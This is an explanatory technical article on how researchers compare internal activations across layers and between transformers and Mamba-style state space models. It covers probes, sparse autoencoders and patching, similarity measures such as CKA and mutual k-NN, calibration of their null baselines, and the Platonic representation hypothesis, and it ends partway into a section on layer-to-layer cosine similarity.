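# Comparing Internal Activations Across Layers and Between Transformers and State Space Models

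## Transformers, state space models and what an activation is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token through attention, an operation that compares tokens with one another. State space models (SSMs) predict the next token without attention. They keep a fixed-size memory of the earlier text and update it at every token. The best-known SSM for language is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. It predicts text about as well as a transformer of similar size.

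Transformers and state space models both have a vector of numbers for each token at every layer, called the token's activation. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, consists largely of reading and altering activations, and most of the work so far has used transformers. If a researcher finds a direction in a transformer's activations that tracks whether the text is in French, or a pair of components that together copy a repeated phrase, should we expect to find the same thing in a model without attention?

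The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. The survey finds decent support for the weak form, from patterns that recur across many models. It finds less for the strong form, where the evidence is mostly similarity scores that have proved fragile. If only the weak form holds, a researcher can expect Mamba to have some mechanism for copying a phrase, but has no reason to expect a detector built on a transformer's activations to work on Mamba's.

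Comparing two transformers cannot settle this, because anything they share might come from attention. A better test is to change the architecture and keep the training text the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first such comparisons in *Towards Universality*. They expected the two architectures to be neither equivalent inside nor wholly different. They wanted to find out because interpretability researchers could then tell how much of their current understanding will still be useful later.

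Some recent models are hybrids, which interleave attention layers with SSM layers or other recurrent layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents an open hybrid of Mamba and attention with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for any one token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) followed in October with two more hybrids. Attention layers are a small minority in this family. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts 52 layers in the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, of which 23 are Mamba-2 (Mamba's successor), 23 process each token separately, and 6 are attention.

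The largest example is Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi blog in July 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, an earlier model from the same company. Most of its token mixing happens in Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent despite its name. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that each such layer keeps a matrix as its memory. At every token, the layer shrinks parts of that matrix at different rates, then adds a correction proportional to the gap between the token's new value and the value the memory already returns.

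Developers build hybrids because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts. NVIDIA says its own hybrids use Mamba layers for efficiency and attention layers for precise recall of specific facts. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at eight billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention outperformed both pure designs. But the two kinds of layer may have less separate roles than NVIDIA's description suggests. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in hybrids help build the query that determines what attention retrieves, so a researcher who understood only the attention layers would miss part of the retrieval mechanism.

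### The two blocks

A transformer is a stack of blocks that all have the same form. Write $r^{(l)}$ for the vector that a token holds after block $l$, and $r^{(0)}$ for the token's starting vector, its embedding. A block makes two additions:

$$r' = r^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(r^{(l-1)}), \qquad r^{(l)} = r' + \mathrm{MLP}_l(r')$$

The first term, attention, moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $t$, the head compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

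$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The second term, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that processes each token on its own. Its hidden units are the "neurons" of older interpretability work.

Since a block only ever adds, $r^{(l)}$ equals the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to block $l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and an "activation" without further qualification is a token's vector in it. (The formulas omit normalisation, a rescaling step that most interpretability work folds into the neighbouring weights.)

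A Mamba block makes one addition where a transformer block makes two:

$$r_t^{(l)} = r_t^{(l-1)} + W_o\,(y_t \circ g_t)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $W_o$ is a learned matrix. The vector $y_t$ comes out of the block's memory, and $g_t$ is a gate. To get $y_t$, the block first multiplies the residual vector by another learned matrix, which gives $u_t$. Then comes the short convolution, which mixes $u_t$ with its counterparts at the three tokens just before:

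$$x_t = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(u_t, u_{t-1}, u_{t-2}, u_{t-3})\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that squashes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The result $x_t$ enters the selective recurrence, the part that gives state space models their name:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The vector $h_t$ is the recurrent state. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ controls how strongly the current token writes to the state, and $C_t$ controls what the block reads out. Mamba also adds a multiple of $x_t$ directly to $y_t$. The gate $g_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g r_t^{(l-1)})$ then scales each entry of $y_t$ depending on the current token, and can bring an entry close to zero.

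In earlier state space models $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every token. Mamba recomputes them from the input, hence "selective". Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, spell out the formulas:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(S_\Delta(x_t)), \quad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \quad B_t = \Delta_t\, S_B(x_t), \quad C_t = S_C(x_t)$$

$S_\Delta$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ are learned linear maps, and softplus keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive. The learned matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so each entry of the state decays by its own factor between 0 and 1. If an entry of $A$ is −1, for example, then with $\Delta_t = 0.1$ about 90% of the old value remains and the new token adds little. With $\Delta_t = 3$, about 5% remains and the same token adds thirty times as much. The step size therefore determines whether the layer mostly skips a token or mostly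 replaces the old state with it.

### Which vectors have a counterpart

The recurrent state and the residual stream are easy to confuse because both accumulate information step by step. Each token has its own residual stream, which passes through all the layers, while each layer has its own recurrent state, which passes through all the tokens. In a grid with the tokens of a text from left to right and the layers from bottom to top, the residual stream runs upwards and the recurrent state runs from left to right.

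They also differ greatly in size. In the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the residual vector has 8,192 numbers, while the state of a single Mamba layer has about 2.1 million (256 heads, 64 channels per head, 128 numbers per channel). An attention layer in the same model stores 512 numbers for each token's keys and values. The attention layer's store is larger than the Mamba state once the text passes 4,096 tokens, and about 240 times larger at the model's full context of a million tokens.

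| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | one vector per token and layer | one vector per token and layer |
| Weights between pairs of tokens | one set per attention head | none in the computation itself |
| MLP neurons | yes | no separate MLP |
| Store of earlier tokens | keys and values, growing with the text | recurrent state of fixed size |
| Short convolution | none | yes |

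Only the first row gives a like-for-like comparison. Ali and colleagues show that one can rewrite Mamba's recurrence as a matrix of attention-like weights, but Mamba never computes that matrix when it runs. The closest candidates for MLP neurons are the values inside the Mamba block after the SiLU function, but Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between those values and Pythia's neurons.

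Most comparisons therefore use only the residual stream. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, say explicitly that they analyse the vectors passed from layer to layer and leave out the state inside the Mamba block. This choice is sensible, but two models could have similar residual vectors while storing information about earlier tokens in quite different ways, and comparing residual streams alone might not reveal the difference. Transformers and Mamba also both build their activations by repeated addition, so a similarity between them could come from that shared design and have little to do with language.

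Even in the residual stream, the fifth entry of a transformer's vector has no particular relation to the fifth entry of Mamba's, because training does not tie a particular meaning to a particular entry. To compare the vectors, researchers need either a similarity measure that does not depend on the choice of axes or a method that first finds meaningful directions in each model.

Kimi K3's residual stream is not a plain running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes 93 layers in eight groups. The model computes the input to each layer as a learned mixture of up to nine vectors, including the embedding and summaries of completed groups. "The activation after layer 40" can therefore reasonably mean more than one thing.

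### Why Pythia and Mamba

Most of the comparisons are between Mamba and Pythia, a suite of transformers that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Both use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a researcher can pair their activations token by token. With different tokenizers, one model might have one vector for "Colosseum" and the other might have three, and the researcher would have to choose which of the three to use. Both models were also trained on the same public dataset, the Pile, so differences between them cannot be due to different training data.

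Wang and colleagues use Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which are close enough in size to compare. The names give the parameter counts in millions. Pythia has about 30 million more parameters because it uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to predict them, while Mamba uses one matrix for both. Residual vectors have 768 entries in both models.

What does not match is the number of layers: 12 in this Pythia and 24 in this Mamba. A transformer block has one part for mixing tokens and another for processing each token separately, while a Mamba block does both jobs at once, so a Mamba of similar size has about twice as many blocks. Counted by additions to the residual stream the two come out equal, since Pythia's 12 blocks add to it twice each and Mamba's 24 add once each. (NVIDIA's layer counts for Nemotron follow that second convention, with attention layers and per-token layers listed separately.)

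Researchers handle the difference in layer count by comparing layers at the same relative depth, meaning a layer's position as a fraction of the total. In the larger pair that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz study, layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and layer 24 of Mamba-1.4B are both at 50%. Wang and colleagues found that features at Pythia's layer $l$ mostly had their best match near Mamba's layer $2l$, as this convention would predict, though equal relative depth doesn't guarantee that two models are at the same stage of processing.

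The comparison between Pythia and Mamba is not fully controlled, because the two models started from different random weights and were trained differently. Either difference could make two models differ even if they had the same architecture. Wang and colleagues estimate the size of that effect by comparing Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another random seed. Pythia and Mamba are also small and old compared with the hybrid models of 2026. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz extend the comparison to a larger pair, Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B, and to the hybrid Jamba2.

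### Probes, autoencoders, circuits and patching

The comparisons rely on a few tools, and we can illustrate all of them with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Rome". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. To test whether layer 6 holds the country of a landmark, researchers can collect the layer's activations at "Colosseum" and several hundred other landmarks, label each with its country, and fit a matrix $W$ with one column per country. Multiplying an activation by $W$ gives each country a score, and the probe predicts the country with the highest score. If the probe also correctly classifies landmarks that were not in its training data, layer 6 contains the information in a form that a linear map can extract, though the model may not use it. A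 probe needs only vectors and their labels, so it works the same way on Mamba as on a transformer.

With a probe the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $r$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot r + b_i), \qquad \hat r = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

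ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat r$ towards $r$ and penalises the sum of the $f_i$, so that most of them are zero for any given token. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 directions for activations of 768 numbers. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it has a single meaning. At "Colosseum", for example, the features for ancient Rome, tourist sights and capitalised names might be nonzero, with nearly all the rest at zero. In practice, an SAE may miss features that the model has, or merge several into one. Wang and colleagues list both as limitations of their study.

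Features and probes describe what an activation contains, while a circuit describes how the model computes with it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For the Colosseum sentence, a transformer's circuit might consist of early MLPs that add "Rome" to the residual stream at "Colosseum", a later attention head that copies it to "of", and the final step that turns it into a prediction. Mamba has no attention heads, so its circuit for the same task must move the information between those two tokens another way. The short convolution reaches back only three tokens in each layer, so the recurrent state probably carries the information most of the way.

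To check a proposed circuit, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save its activations. Then they run it on "The Parthenon is in the city of", where the right answer is "Athens", but replace the activation at one token and layer with the saved one. If the prediction changes from "Athens" to "Rome", that activation carries the information that decides the answer. Repeating the swap for every token and layer shows where the information is and at which layer it moves from one token to another. Path patching is a finer version that lets the change spread only along chosen connections and holds everything else at its original value.

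Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it shows an effect on the output, but it can also mislead. Mixture-of-experts layers, which the Nemotron hybrids and Kimi K3 all contain, send each token to a few of many small MLPs. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch can change which of those MLPs a later layer selects, making it hard to separate the effect of the patched information from the effect of the new selection.

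Patching the residual stream works the same way in both architectures. Researchers can also patch Mamba's recurrent state, $h_t$. Wang and colleagues patched it one layer at a time to find where Mamba stores the information needed to continue a repeated sequence. The two kinds of patch test different things because overwriting a residual vector changes the model's representation of one token at one depth, while overwriting $h_t$ replaces everything the layer's long-term memory has kept from the text so far.

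## How similarity between activations is measured and when the scores mislead

Suppose we run Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the same 1,000 tokens and save the residual vectors at one layer of each. This gives two tables with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. The rows correspond but the columns do not, because a network can hold the same information in many coordinate systems. If we multiply every activation $x$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and multiply the weights $W$ that read it by $A^{-1}$, the next layer gets exactly what it got before:

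$$(xA)(A^{-1}W) = xW$$

A network's random starting weights partly determine which of these equivalent versions it ends up with. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) mentions the simplest cases, in which one network's activations might equal another's except for the order of the axes or some flipped signs.

Researchers disagree about which changes of coordinates a similarity measure should ignore, and this is the main difference between the measures they use.

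### Five measures

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ are the first and second models' tables, with each column's mean subtracted. Both have $n$ rows, one per input. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The most permissive approach is to fit a linear map. We look for the matrix $B$ that best turns $Y$ into $X$, and report the share of $X$'s variance that it reproduces:

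$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Any invertible linear change to $Y$ leaves $R^2$ the same, because refitting $B$ undoes it. A linear change to $X$ can alter $R^2$, so predicting Mamba from Pythia may give a different score from predicting Pythia from Mamba. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a related method, is unaffected by invertible linear changes to either $X$ or $Y$.

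This permissiveness becomes a problem when there are few inputs. With 500 landmarks and 768 numbers per activation, $B$ can fit $X$ perfectly even if $Y$ is random noise. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map cannot tell representations apart once they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Testing the fitted map on new inputs helps, because a map that has only fitted noise will fail on them.

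Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) converts this distance into the score $1 - d/\|Y\|_F$, which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a poor one. Doubling every value in $Y$ changes the score, unless the researcher first rescales both tables to the same overall size.

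The remaining three measures avoid matching coordinates at all. They compare inputs with one another inside each model, then check whether the two models agree. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, uses inner products. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and CKA is the cosine similarity between that matrix and its counterpart in the second:

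$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Rotating either model's activations or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single axis does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they found that networks trained from different random initial weights have similar directions of large variance, which they argue a good measure should count as similarity. In their experiments, CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks where CCA-based measures failed.

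Distance-matrix correlation, better known as representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. We list the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and compute the rank correlation $\rho_S$ (Spearman's) between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_S(D_X, D_Y)$$

Since only ranks count, any distortion that keeps all the distances in the same order leaves the score alone.

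Mutual k-NN uses even less information. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first model and $N_Y(i)$ the same in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mutual } k\text{-NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe this measure as invariant to global linear transformations, which is too strong. For three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first point is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three is a linear transformation, and it makes the third point the nearest neighbour instead.

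| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | no effect | no effect | no effect if applied to $Y$ |
| Procrustes | no effect | changes the score | changes the score |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Distance-matrix correlation | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Mutual k-NN | no effect | no effect | can change the score |

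### How one direction can dominate CKA

Suppose two models share a single direction. Each input has the same position along it in both models, and the variance of these positions is 100. Each model also has 100 other directions, each with variance 1, that are unrelated to the other model's. We assume for now that there are enough inputs for chance correlations to vanish.

Divided by $n$, the matrix $X^\top X$ then has one entry of 100 and a hundred entries of 1 on its diagonal, and so does $Y^\top Y$. The matrix $X^\top Y$ has a single nonzero entry, 100. So

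$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 100 \cdot 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.99$$

The shared direction accounts for only half of each model's variance (100 out of 200), but CKA uses squared variances, so this large direction dominates the score. A fitted linear map gives $R^2 = 0.5$ for the same pair. Gröger and colleagues' Procrustes score is 0 because the unrelated directions of both models add to the error, making it as large as the activations themselves.

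Whitening transforms activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. If we whiten both models' activations first, the shared direction counts no more than any other, and CKA falls to $1/101$, or about 0.01. Both scores are correct. CKA is high without whitening because the models share most of their large-scale layout, and low with whitening because they share only one direction in 101.

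The difficulty is greater when the two models spread their variance differently. Transformers are typically more anisotropic than Mamba (the measurements come in a later section), meaning that more of their variance lies in a few directions. Let us keep the first model as it was and give the second model a variance of 1 in all 101 directions:

| Pair of models | CKA | CKA after whitening |
|---|---|---|
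| Both anisotropic, sharing only the large direction | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One anisotropic, one isotropic, sharing only that direction | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One anisotropic, one isotropic, sharing all 101 directions | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The two models in the last row contain exactly the same information, and their only difference is that one stretches a single axis by a factor of ten. Yet their CKA is 0.20, compared with 0.99 for the pair in the first row. So a CKA of 0.9 between two transformers and 0.2 between a transformer and a Mamba would not be enough to show that the architectures learn different things.

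Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call this effect an artifact and whiten before computing CKA. They use zero-phase component analysis (ZCA), which multiplies each model's activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\tilde X = X\,\Sigma_X^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde Y = Y\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$$

They estimate $\Sigma$ from 10,000 tokens of general text and then apply the result to facts of one kind, such as countries' capitals. Estimating it from the capitals alone would have given them equal variance in every direction in both models, erasing the shape they wanted to compare.

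Whitening also gives a direction that holds almost nothing but noise as much weight as the largest one. And if a researcher whitens with the same inputs used for the comparison, applying an invertible linear map to the activations no longer changes the score, so Kornblith and colleagues' result applies and the measure stops being informative when there are few inputs. It makes sense to report CKA both with and without whitening, because a difference between the two scores gives information about how the models distribute their variance.

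### What unrelated activations score

So far we have assumed unlimited inputs. In a real experiment, where inputs are limited, two unrelated sets of activations can get a high score. The score a measure gives to unrelated activations is its null baseline.

For CKA we can work it out roughly. Take two independent models with $d$ directions of variance 1 each. With $n$ inputs, a column of $X$ and a column of $Y$ will have a squared correlation of about $1/n$ by chance. This is tiny, but there are $d^2$ pairs of columns, so the numerator of CKA comes to about $d^2/n$. The denominator comes to about $d + d^2/n$, where the first term is the models' actual variance and the second is again chance correlation. Hence

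$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

For activations of 2,048 numbers each, the width of Pythia-1.4B, this is 0.67 with 1,000 inputs, 0.17 with 10,000, and 0.02 with 100,000. Gröger and colleagues derive the same dependence on the ratio of width to sample size and confirm it with simulated Gaussian and heavy-tailed data.

The score is still inflated when the two models really are related. If the true CKA between two isotropic models of this width is 0.25, 1,000 inputs will give a score of about 0.75. A larger pair of models can therefore look more similar than a smaller pair just because its activation vectors have more dimensions.

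Mutual k-NN is much less affected by this problem. If the two models are unrelated, each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model are in effect a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs with respect to its neighbours in the other model, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$. For $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is about 0.01 at any width.

Width is not quite the right quantity for CKA, however. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

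$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a model's principal directions in the sample, and PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the model effectively uses. The anisotropic model in our example has 101 directions but a participation ratio of about 4. Two unrelated models of that kind would have a CKA of 0.004 on 1,000 inputs, while two unrelated isotropic models of the same width would have a CKA of 0.09. By this formula, if Mamba is the more isotropic architecture, two unrelated Mambas will tend to have a higher CKA than two unrelated transformers of equal width, with a mixed pair in between. Whitening also raises the baseline, because it makes activations as isotropic as possible.

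Searching over layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. That means 12 × 24 = 288 comparisons for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and 24 × 48 = 1,152 for the 1.4B pair. Even if no layers are related, the best of 1,152 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 288. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But in their simulations with independent random layers, the maximum CKA was visibly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Neighbouring layers in a real network are similar to each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than the number of pairs.

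### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score as usual. If the plan is to report the best layer pair, compute every pair and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's tables, so that the activation for "Colosseum" in one model now sits opposite the activation for some random token in the other. Use the same shuffle for all layers.
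3. Recompute the score on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layer pair. Repeat this $K$ times with new shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Put the real score and the $K$ shuffled scores in order and read off a threshold $\tau$ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 5%, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values.
5. Rescale, so that a score at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

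$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25 and a measured CKA of 0.75, the threshold would be about 0.67. The calibrated score is then $(0.75 - 0.67)/(1 - 0.67)$, or about 0.25, which matches the true value. Real activations are less tidy than this example. On simulated data, the calibrated score also agrees closely with a bias-corrected version of CKA that other researchers had derived algebraically.

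The shuffling step assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when there is no relationship between the two models' activations. Tokens from running text often aren't, because tokens from the same recipe, for example, resemble each other in almost any model. Shuffling single tokens ignores this grouping, so two models could score above the threshold merely because both separate recipes from news. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. For language models, this could mean exchanging whole documents or taking only one token from each, as Wolfram and Schein do when they compare activations at the last token of 2,048 separate texts.

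### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

These corrections matter for a well-known claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that images and text are both partial records of the same world, and that fewer representations of it work well for many tasks than for a few. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks had more similar nearest neighbours. They also ran language models on Wikipedia captions and vision models on the matching images. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

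If they are right, a good transformer and a good state space model should come to represent text in similar ways, regardless of how each moves information between tokens.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-caption pairs from the same dataset and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. With linear CKA, this correlation was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. With Procrustes, which they ran on a subset of the models, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. With mutual k-NN, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 model pairs were still more similar than chance under both kinds of measure, so calibration mainly reduced the growth of CKA with capability.

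Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close points, and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The models agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how near the neighbours are. They therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The Platonic hypothesis implies this claim, since models with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbours, but models can share neighbours without sharing their overall geometry. Because similarity has no true scale to check against, they report whether calibrated evidence for convergence exists, and do not treat a lack of evidence as proof that there is no convergence. They also leave open why neighbourhoods would converge when the global geometry does not.

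The neighbourhoods used in these comparisons may not be very local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million images and captions while keeping $k$ at 10, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the pool, so the two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but disagree on the detail within them. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools.

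Transformers and Mamba both process text, so the second result is probably the better guide to how they would behave. The choice of $k$ and $n$ still matters when we compare studies. Wolfram and Schein use the 10 nearest of 2,048 texts (0.5%), while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use the 10 nearest of 10,000 tokens (0.1%). The same overlap would mean finer agreement at 0.1%.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues varied two things at once. Mutual k-NN uses only nearby points and only their identities, whereas CKA uses all points and numerical values. To separate these differences, the paper computes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap grew with capability even after calibration. The growth flattened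 out when shared links also had to have similar lengths, and the same happened with neighbours. The paper concludes that models are converging on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues found a weakness in this argument. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. Most of the supposedly global agreement was therefore agreement about nearest neighbours.

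Shi and colleagues also criticise the calibration. When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the layer with the highest null baseline sets the threshold, even if another layer gave the best real score. If that baseline rises with model size faster than the real score does, calibration can remove a genuine trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this change is weak evidence because it comes from only three model sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle and end of each network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested.

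That result depended on preparing the activations as Huh and colleagues had. With a simpler normalisation, the trends at mid depth in the BLOOMZ family reversed for both CKA and mutual k-NN. Trends of this kind should therefore be checked with more than one way of preparing the activations. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is currently stronger than the evidence for shared global geometry, but Gröger and colleagues have not refuted the latter. Their study includes only transformers, so it doesn't show whether convergence extends to an architecture without attention. When comparing Pythia with Mamba, it is safest to fix the layer pairs beforehand, for instance by relative depth, and to calibrate each pair separately.

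### What a high score leaves open

A transformer and a Mamba could get a high calibrated score at some layer even if they reached similar activations through different steps, because the residual vectors contain only the result of the computation. In the Colosseum example, both models might have nearly the same vector at the word "of", encoding "Rome", even if an attention head brought that information there in the transformer and the recurrent state did so in the Mamba.

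The parts of the activation that determine the output may also be too small to affect the score. In the example with a CKA of 0.99, the 100 unrelated directions could still determine the next token in each model.

A low score doesn't prove that two networks compute different things either. Shi and colleagues analyse a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They prove that, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two training runs can produce networks with identical outputs but a CKA below 1 between their internal activations. More training data does not bring the CKA up to 1.

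Even when two models place the same texts close together, we may not know what those texts have in common. Wolfram and Schein took a text about ice climbing and found its ten nearest neighbours in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, two transformers from different companies. Seven of the ten were the same. These seven, which included a quiz about a baking show and a report on a criminal charge in Sweden, had no common topic, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At later layers the two models again shared most of their neighbours, but these were completely different texts, and Wolfram and Schein could not find a similar feature linking them.

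*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this difficulty to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night, its correlations with the world don't determine whether it represents only horses or the broader category "horse or cow at night". Similarity scores are built from correlations of this sort, so they cannot show whether two models with matching activations both represent the end of an article, the word "Twitter", or something else that occurs alongside these in the test data.

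Model stitching is a more demanding test because it requires one model to work with another's activations. Huh and colleagues describe connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted linear map plus a constant shift. If the combined network still performs well, the second network can use what the first one produces. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with image classifiers trained on different datasets and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. A successful stitch from Pythia into Mamba would show that Mamba's later layers can use Pythia's activations, but not whether the two models produce their activations in the same way.

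## How activations change from layer to layer in each architecture

Comparing the layers of one model is easier than comparing two models, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Layers 10 and 11, for example, share the same axes, so researchers can measure the angle between a token's vectors at those layers without matching coordinates first. They can then compare how this angle changes with depth in a transformer and in a Mamba model.

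*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares how activations change from layer to layer in two 32-layer transformers (GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B) and two 64-layer state space models (Mamba-2.8B and Mamba2-2.7B). It also includes the smaller Mamba2-130M to examine the effect of size. All five models were trained on the Pile.

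The models processed prompts for two retrieval tasks. In the first, a prompt contains a question and several documents, only one of which holds the answer. In the second, it contains a list of paired random 128-bit identifiers, and the model has to return the partner of a given identifier. Prompts ranged from 300 to 4,000 tokens, but the similarity measurements use 2,000-token prompts, about the longest that the two transformers can handle.

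### Two cosine measures

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Hoang and colleagues used it in two ways. One compares a token with itself one layer later, and the other averages over all pairs of the $n$ tokens within a layer:

$$\cos\big(r_t^{(l)}, r_t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(r_i^{(l)}, r_j^{(l)}\big)$$

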